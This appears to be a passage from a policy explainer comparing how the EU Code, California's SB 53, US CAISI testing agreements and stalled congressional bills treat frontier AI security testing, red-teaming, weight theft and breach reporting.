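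The Code's security measures include outside reviews, red-teaming and bounties for people who report flaws. Companies have some freedom to decide what is appropriate and can use other measures that achieve the same goals. The Code doesn't set a team size, a budget or a minimum length for a test. Its requirement that companies give independent evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources" applies to model evaluations rather than security tests. Hurel and colleagues note that even for model evaluations, "sufficient access" has no agreed meaning.

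California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must explain how the developer protects unreleased weights from theft and tampering, and how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the safeguards against them. The law doesn't require a red-team attack or an independent security audit. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks or about whether a company follows its framework, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Specific public promises therefore carry legal risk, which may encourage companies to make vague ones.

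The two systems also differ on reporting theft, though both depend on the developer noticing it. Under SB 53, a theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury, so a state that quietly copied a model might not trigger a report. Signatories to the EU Code must report a serious security breach, including the exfiltration of weights, within five days of learning about it.

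In the United States, the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has voluntary testing agreements with frontier developers. Its 2026 agreements mainly cover evaluations of models before release and research related to national security. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had earlier given American and British government researchers access to models, training data, and the filters that screen requests and answers. The researchers were testing whether attackers could misuse the models. Testing under this type of agreement can reveal a serious flaw in a model's safeguards without anyone checking whether an intruder could copy its weights.

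The news outlet Transformer reported on 4 December 2026 that none of three major proposals in Congress to regulate frontier AI had become law, including a draft SAFE AI Act that would place government evaluators inside AI companies.
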